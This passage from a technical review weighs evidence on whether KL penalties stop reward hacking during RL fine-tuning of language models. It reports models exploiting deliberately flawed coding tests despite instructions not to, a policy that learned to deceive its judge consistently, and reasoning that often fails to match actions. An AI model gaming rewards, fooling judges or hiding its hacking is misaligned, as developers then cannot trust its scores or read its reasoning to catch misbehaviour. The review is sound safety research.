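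Stopping in time is hard without a gold reward. Gao and colleagues observed that without a penalty, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps. In the example, a policy that trains for twice as many steps as it needs to reach the peak ends up at about 30 nats, with its gold reward down to 0.83. The proxy reward would not show this decline. But choosing $\beta$ involves the same difficulty, because the developer has to guess which coefficient will make the run settle near the peak.

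In Gao and colleagues' runs without a penalty, PPO still limited each update. Their experiment therefore compared a trust region alone with a trust region plus a reference penalty, and it can't show what happens without either. They say they don't know why PPO's limit seems to cause less over-optimization than an explicit penalty does.

Lambert writes in his textbook that a higher KL penalty reduces over-optimization at a given KL distance, but he doesn't cite an experiment for this claim. Gao and colleagues found instead that a penalty widened the gap between the proxy and gold rewards and didn't measurably change the gold reward.

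### A sweep with a language model as judge

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the gold-model design with newer and larger models. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They used it to score about 164,000 responses on a scale from 0 to 9, and trained smaller Qwen3 models to predict those scores. They then used the smaller judges' scores as the reward in GRPO runs of up to 1,200 steps.

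Some judges gave a score without first writing out any reasoning. Most policies trained against these judges eventually got the highest possible score from them, but the gold judge's scores rose and then fell. Larger training judges allowed a higher peak and delayed the fall, but no size prevented it. The largest, with 14 billion parameters, agreed closely with the gold judge on ordinary responses (0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement). This agreement before training did not guarantee that the judge would stay reliable once a policy optimized against it.

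The researchers then added a reference penalty to runs with this 14-billion-parameter judge and Llama-3.1-8B as the policy. They tried coefficients of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and compared them with no penalty. All the policies showed similar reward hacking when scored with the gold judge.

Liu and colleagues describe this as consistent with the 2022 result, but it is less favorable to the penalty. Gao and colleagues found no advantage at equal KL divergence, so a penalty could still prevent reward hacking by limiting how far the policy moves. In the judge experiment, even the strongest penalty apparently failed to do that. However, the experiment covered only one policy and one judge, and the researchers report the result as a plot with a short summary rather than a table of scores.

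The penalties may also have been too weak. GRPO measures rewards in standard deviations, and if each response to a prompt gets either a high score or a low score, the two scores are always at least two standard deviations apart. With $\beta=0.1$, the formula for the optimal penalized policy then allows the odds of a high-scoring response to grow by a factor of at least $e^{20}$, or about 500 million. An exploit that the reference policy would produce once in a million responses could still make up nearly all of the trained policy's responses.

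In the same study, some of the training judges wrote out their reasoning before scoring, after learning from the gold judge's own reasoning. Policies trained against these judges also earned high scores from the gold judge, but when the researchers read more than 100 of one policy's outputs, they found that it had learned to deceive the judge consistently. The same policy scored about 90% on the creative writing part of a public benchmark, where a different model was the judge. In any experiment of this kind, a high gold score doesn't rule out reward hacking, because the gold judge is a model that can itself be deceived.

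### Math problems with two kinds of reward

Math problems avoid this difficulty because researchers can compare each final answer with a known one. In the experiment where training without a penalty reduced a model's accuracy to 1.9%, Ackermann and colleagues trained two small Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. In one version a program checked the answers, and in the other a language model judge with 1.5 billion parameters scored them. The judge was given the correct answer but could still give a wrong one a high score.

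Everything else about the reward stayed the same, so the drop in real accuracy from the first version to the second roughly measures the damage from the judge's errors. The table gives accuracy on test problems in per cent, with the difference in the last column.

| Model and method | Program checks answers | Language model judges answers | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, no regularization | 52.1 | 20.7 | 31.4 |
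| 0.5B, KL penalty | 44.2 | 24.2 | 20.0 |
| 0.5B, gradient regularization | 56.2 | 41.0 | 15.2 |
| 1.5B, no regularization | 72.9 | 1.9 | 71.0 |
| 1.5B, KL penalty | 72.4 | 55.5 | 16.9 |
| 1.5B, gradient regularization | 75.7 | 67.8 | 7.9 |

Training against the judge improved the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which started at 37.5%, when the penalty was applied, but ruined it without the penalty. When the program checked the answers, the penalty lowered the score by only half a percentage point. These results are the best evidence that a reference penalty can prevent reward hacking.

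The smaller model gives much weaker support. The penalty raised its accuracy with the judge by 3.5 points, less than the standard deviation of 3.8 points across the three runs without a penalty. With the program, the penalty lowered accuracy by 7.9 points, which is the main reason the drop in the last column is smaller with the penalty.

Ackermann and colleagues report three random seeds for each method with the 0.5-billion-parameter model but no repeats with the larger one, so the contrast between 1.9% and 55.5% may rest on a single run of each method. They also used $\beta=0.05$ throughout, a value carried over from their other experiments, rather than tuning the penalty. A different coefficient might have reduced reward hacking more in the small model or lowered its performance less.

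### Gradient regularization

The best results in the table come from a method that uses no reference policy. Like reference resets, gradient regularization leads training toward flat optima, where Ackermann and colleagues expect less reward hacking. It does this directly, by adding a cost for a large gradient. Each update takes three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss, $g_1$, at the current weights.
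2. Shift the weights by $\varepsilon g_1$, a small move in the direction that makes the loss worse, and compute the gradient again on the same responses. Call it $g_2$.
3. Restore the original weights and update them with $g_1+\frac{\gamma}{\varepsilon}(g_2-g_1)$, where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the regularization.

On a flat part of the loss, $g_1$ and $g_2$ are nearly equal, so the extra term is close to zero. Near a narrow peak in the reward, the gradient changes quickly, so the extra term is large and steers training away. In the math experiments, $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$ were both 0.001, which makes the combined gradient equal to $g_2$, so the model learned from the gradient at a slightly worse version of itself.

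Gradient regularization adds little to training time. In one set of experiments, it raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds. It also made up for a weaker judge. A regularized 0.5-billion-parameter policy did as well under a 1.5-billion-parameter judge as an unregularized policy did under a 4-billion-parameter one.

Gradient regularization doesn't measure distance from any earlier policy, so it is neither a trust region nor a reference penalty. It reduced reward hacking in these tests without limiting how far the policy could move. Like resets, it could still lead to an optimum that is flat but wrong. Ackermann and colleagues did not observe this, but if it happened, nothing in the method would pull the policy back toward the starting model.

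### Instruction following

The same researchers compared the methods on AlpacaFarm, a data set of general instructions. They trained a reward model on pairs of responses labelled by GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model from OpenAI. GPT-4.1 Nano also judged the final policies, so it served as the gold model. The table gives the percentage of cases in which it preferred a policy's response to the reference response.

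| Training | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 12.8 | 20.6 | 26.3 |
| No regularization | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 |
| KL penalty | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 |
| KL penalty with reference resets | 17.4 | 27.1 | 49.2 |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 |

The KL penalty helped at every size. Every run in the table also used early stopping, based on the win rate on the training prompts, so the penalty provided a benefit beyond that of early stopping. This conflicts with Gao and colleagues' finding.

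The difference in baselines may explain some of the conflict. Ackermann and colleagues took one gradient step per batch, so clipping never took effect and their unregularized policies had neither constraint. Gao and colleagues' unpenalized policies still had PPO's limit on each update. Tuning may explain more of the conflict, since Ackermann and colleagues searched for the best penalty coefficient at each model size. They put the penalty in the loss with TRL's standard estimator, so the comparison doesn't show how well a penalty with the correct gradient would have done.

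The quality of the reward model mattered more than the choice of regularizer. Ackermann and colleagues repeated the pipeline for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, from the initial fine-tuning onward, to get three reward models. The final win rates under the KL penalty with these reward models were 25.1%, 27.6% and 38.5%. For any one reward model, the three regularized methods differed by at most 6 points. Gradient regularization did best with the two weaker reward models, and reference resets with the strongest.

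### Easy rewards and hard questions

Ackermann and colleagues also describe a kind of over-optimization that doesn't require an error in any single reward. On GSM8K, a policy could earn up to 2 points for a correct answer and up to 3 for following the requested format, which was easier to learn. Without regularization, the 0.5-billion-parameter model concentrated on the format and ended with lower accuracy. With gradient regularization, it followed the format slightly less well and solved more problems.

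They saw something similar on MATH, a set of harder competition problems, where a rule-based check supplied the reward. They grouped the test questions by how often the model could answer that kind of question before training. In the hardest group, accuracy without regularization rose from 11.7% to 15.2% in the first 250 steps, then fell to 14.3% by step 1,000. With gradient regularization, it reached 16.2%. In the easiest group, accuracy kept rising after step 250 with both methods.

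The researchers may go too far in interpreting this as the policy focusing on easy questions to hack the reward. Without regularization, accuracy fell after step 250 in four of the five groups, including on questions the model could already answer most of the time. A policy that exploits its reward should gain more of it, so such a broad decline looks more like ordinary overfitting or instability. The MATH experiment also had no run with a KL penalty, so it provides no evidence about whether one would help.

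### Counting hacks in coding tasks

The experiments described so far measure reward hacking indirectly, as a gap between two scores. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a 2026 paper by Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute, counts it directly. The team trained four open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters on programming problems whose tests had deliberate flaws. The prompt told the models about the flaws and asked them not to exploit them. The problems were so hard that honest solutions rarely earned a reward.

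The researchers trained each of the four models with $\beta$ set to 0, 0.005 and 0.02. Each model learned to hack under most of these settings. In a wider sweep with one of the 32-billion-parameter models, they varied the wording of the prompt and raised $\beta$ as high as 0.1. Models with a lower $\beta$ learned to hack faster and more consistently, so the penalty mainly delayed hacking. For later experiments, which required models that hack, they set $\beta$ to zero.

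The penalty also had an unexpected drawback, which was that the reasoning these models write before answering less often matched what they then did. In a comparison between two runs of the 7-billion-parameter model, hacking rates were similar, but mismatches were substantially more common at $\beta=0.02$ than with no penalty. Golechha and colleagues treated this as tentative because they had only two such comparisons. Later runs with three seeds at each setting showed the same difference in the 32-billion-parameter model. Language models checked for the mismatches, which adds some uncertainty.

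This matters because developers can read a model's reasoning to find out whether it is hacking. If a penalty leaves the hacking rate about the same but makes the reasoning a less reliable sign of hacking, the penalty could reduce safety overall.

The team mainly wanted to know whether models that learn to hack also behave badly in unrelated situations. They report more of this misbehaviour without a penalty, but the 7-billion-parameter model's average misbehaviour rate was almost the same with no penalty (4.0%) as at $\beta=0.02$ (4.3%). The researchers also caution that unreliable reasoning may make misbehaviour harder for their tests to detect, so a lower rate under a penalty would be hard to interpret.

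Exploits were available in the experiment and honest success was rare, so it doesn't measure how often hacking would appear in ordinary training. There were also few different exploits, and the researchers think the models may have memorized them.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement among experiments disappears when we set aside comparisons of training quality. To test whether the penalty guards against reward hacking, a comparison needs a reward with flaws that a policy could find and a separate measure that would reveal when the policy exploits them.

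| Comparison | Exploitable reward | Outside check | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, equal KL | learned reward model | gold reward model | safety, apart from the benefit of stopping sooner |
| Liu and colleagues, range of $\beta$ | learned judge | gold judge | safety |
| Ackermann and colleagues, GSM8K with a judge | language model judge | known answers | safety |
| Ackermann and colleagues, AlpacaFarm | learned reward model | GPT-4.1 Nano | safety and training quality together |
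| Golechha and colleagues, coding | flawed tests | direct count of hacks | safety |
| Ackermann and colleagues, GSM8K with a program | few known exploits | known answers | training quality |
| Ackermann and colleagues, MATH | few known exploits | known answers | training quality, without a KL penalty |

The 0.5-billion-parameter model's fall from 52.1% to 44.2% therefore shows that a penalty can slow useful learning, but it isn't evidence that the penalty fails as a safeguard. Liu and colleagues also trained some of their judges with RL and left out the penalty because it didn't improve the judges' performance, so that decision was about training quality too.

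The type of exploit may explain much of the difference among the comparisons that do test safety. In the GSM8K experiment, the policies that fooled the judge relied on odd formatting that the starting model would seldom produce. Each token of such text adds to the KL divergence. Suppose an exploit takes 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.1 under the reference policy. Producing it every time adds about 230 nats. At $\beta=0.05$, that is a penalty of 11.5 units of reward, while the reward in that experiment was at most 5.

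In the coding experiment, the prompt had already described the exploits, so the policy mostly just had to decide to use one. As noted earlier, a KL penalty restrains decisions much less than wording. Always making a decision that the reference policy makes 1% of the time would incur a penalty of only 0.09 units of reward at $\beta=0.02$, while passing the tests earned 4. It is unclear which kind of exploit the policies in the judge sweep found. Heavy-tailed reward errors could also defeat a penalty, but none of these experiments tested for them.

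The judge sweep and the coding runs used GRPO or a variant of it, with $\beta$ no higher than 0.1. On GRPO's scale, if an exploit starts at one response in a thousand, keeping it below one in a hundred takes a $\beta$ of roughly 0.9 or more. The experiments show that the penalties developers commonly use can fail, but not whether a much stronger one would work. Such a penalty would probably also prevent a good deal of useful learning.

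A penalty that only delays hacking will appear to prevent it if the training run ends before the hacking starts. The coding sweep showed such a delay. A delay may also explain why a coefficient of 0.05 seemed to protect the larger model in Ackermann and colleagues' math experiments. A longer run with the same settings would show whether that model's accuracy stays near 55.5% or eventually falls as well.

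Model size is a less convincing explanation. The penalty helped most with a small model and did little for models of 7 billion parameters and above, but those experiments also differed in task, reward and coefficient. When Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters without a penalty, the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was about the same. The coding experiment varied both model size and $\beta$, and hacking appeared in models of every size.
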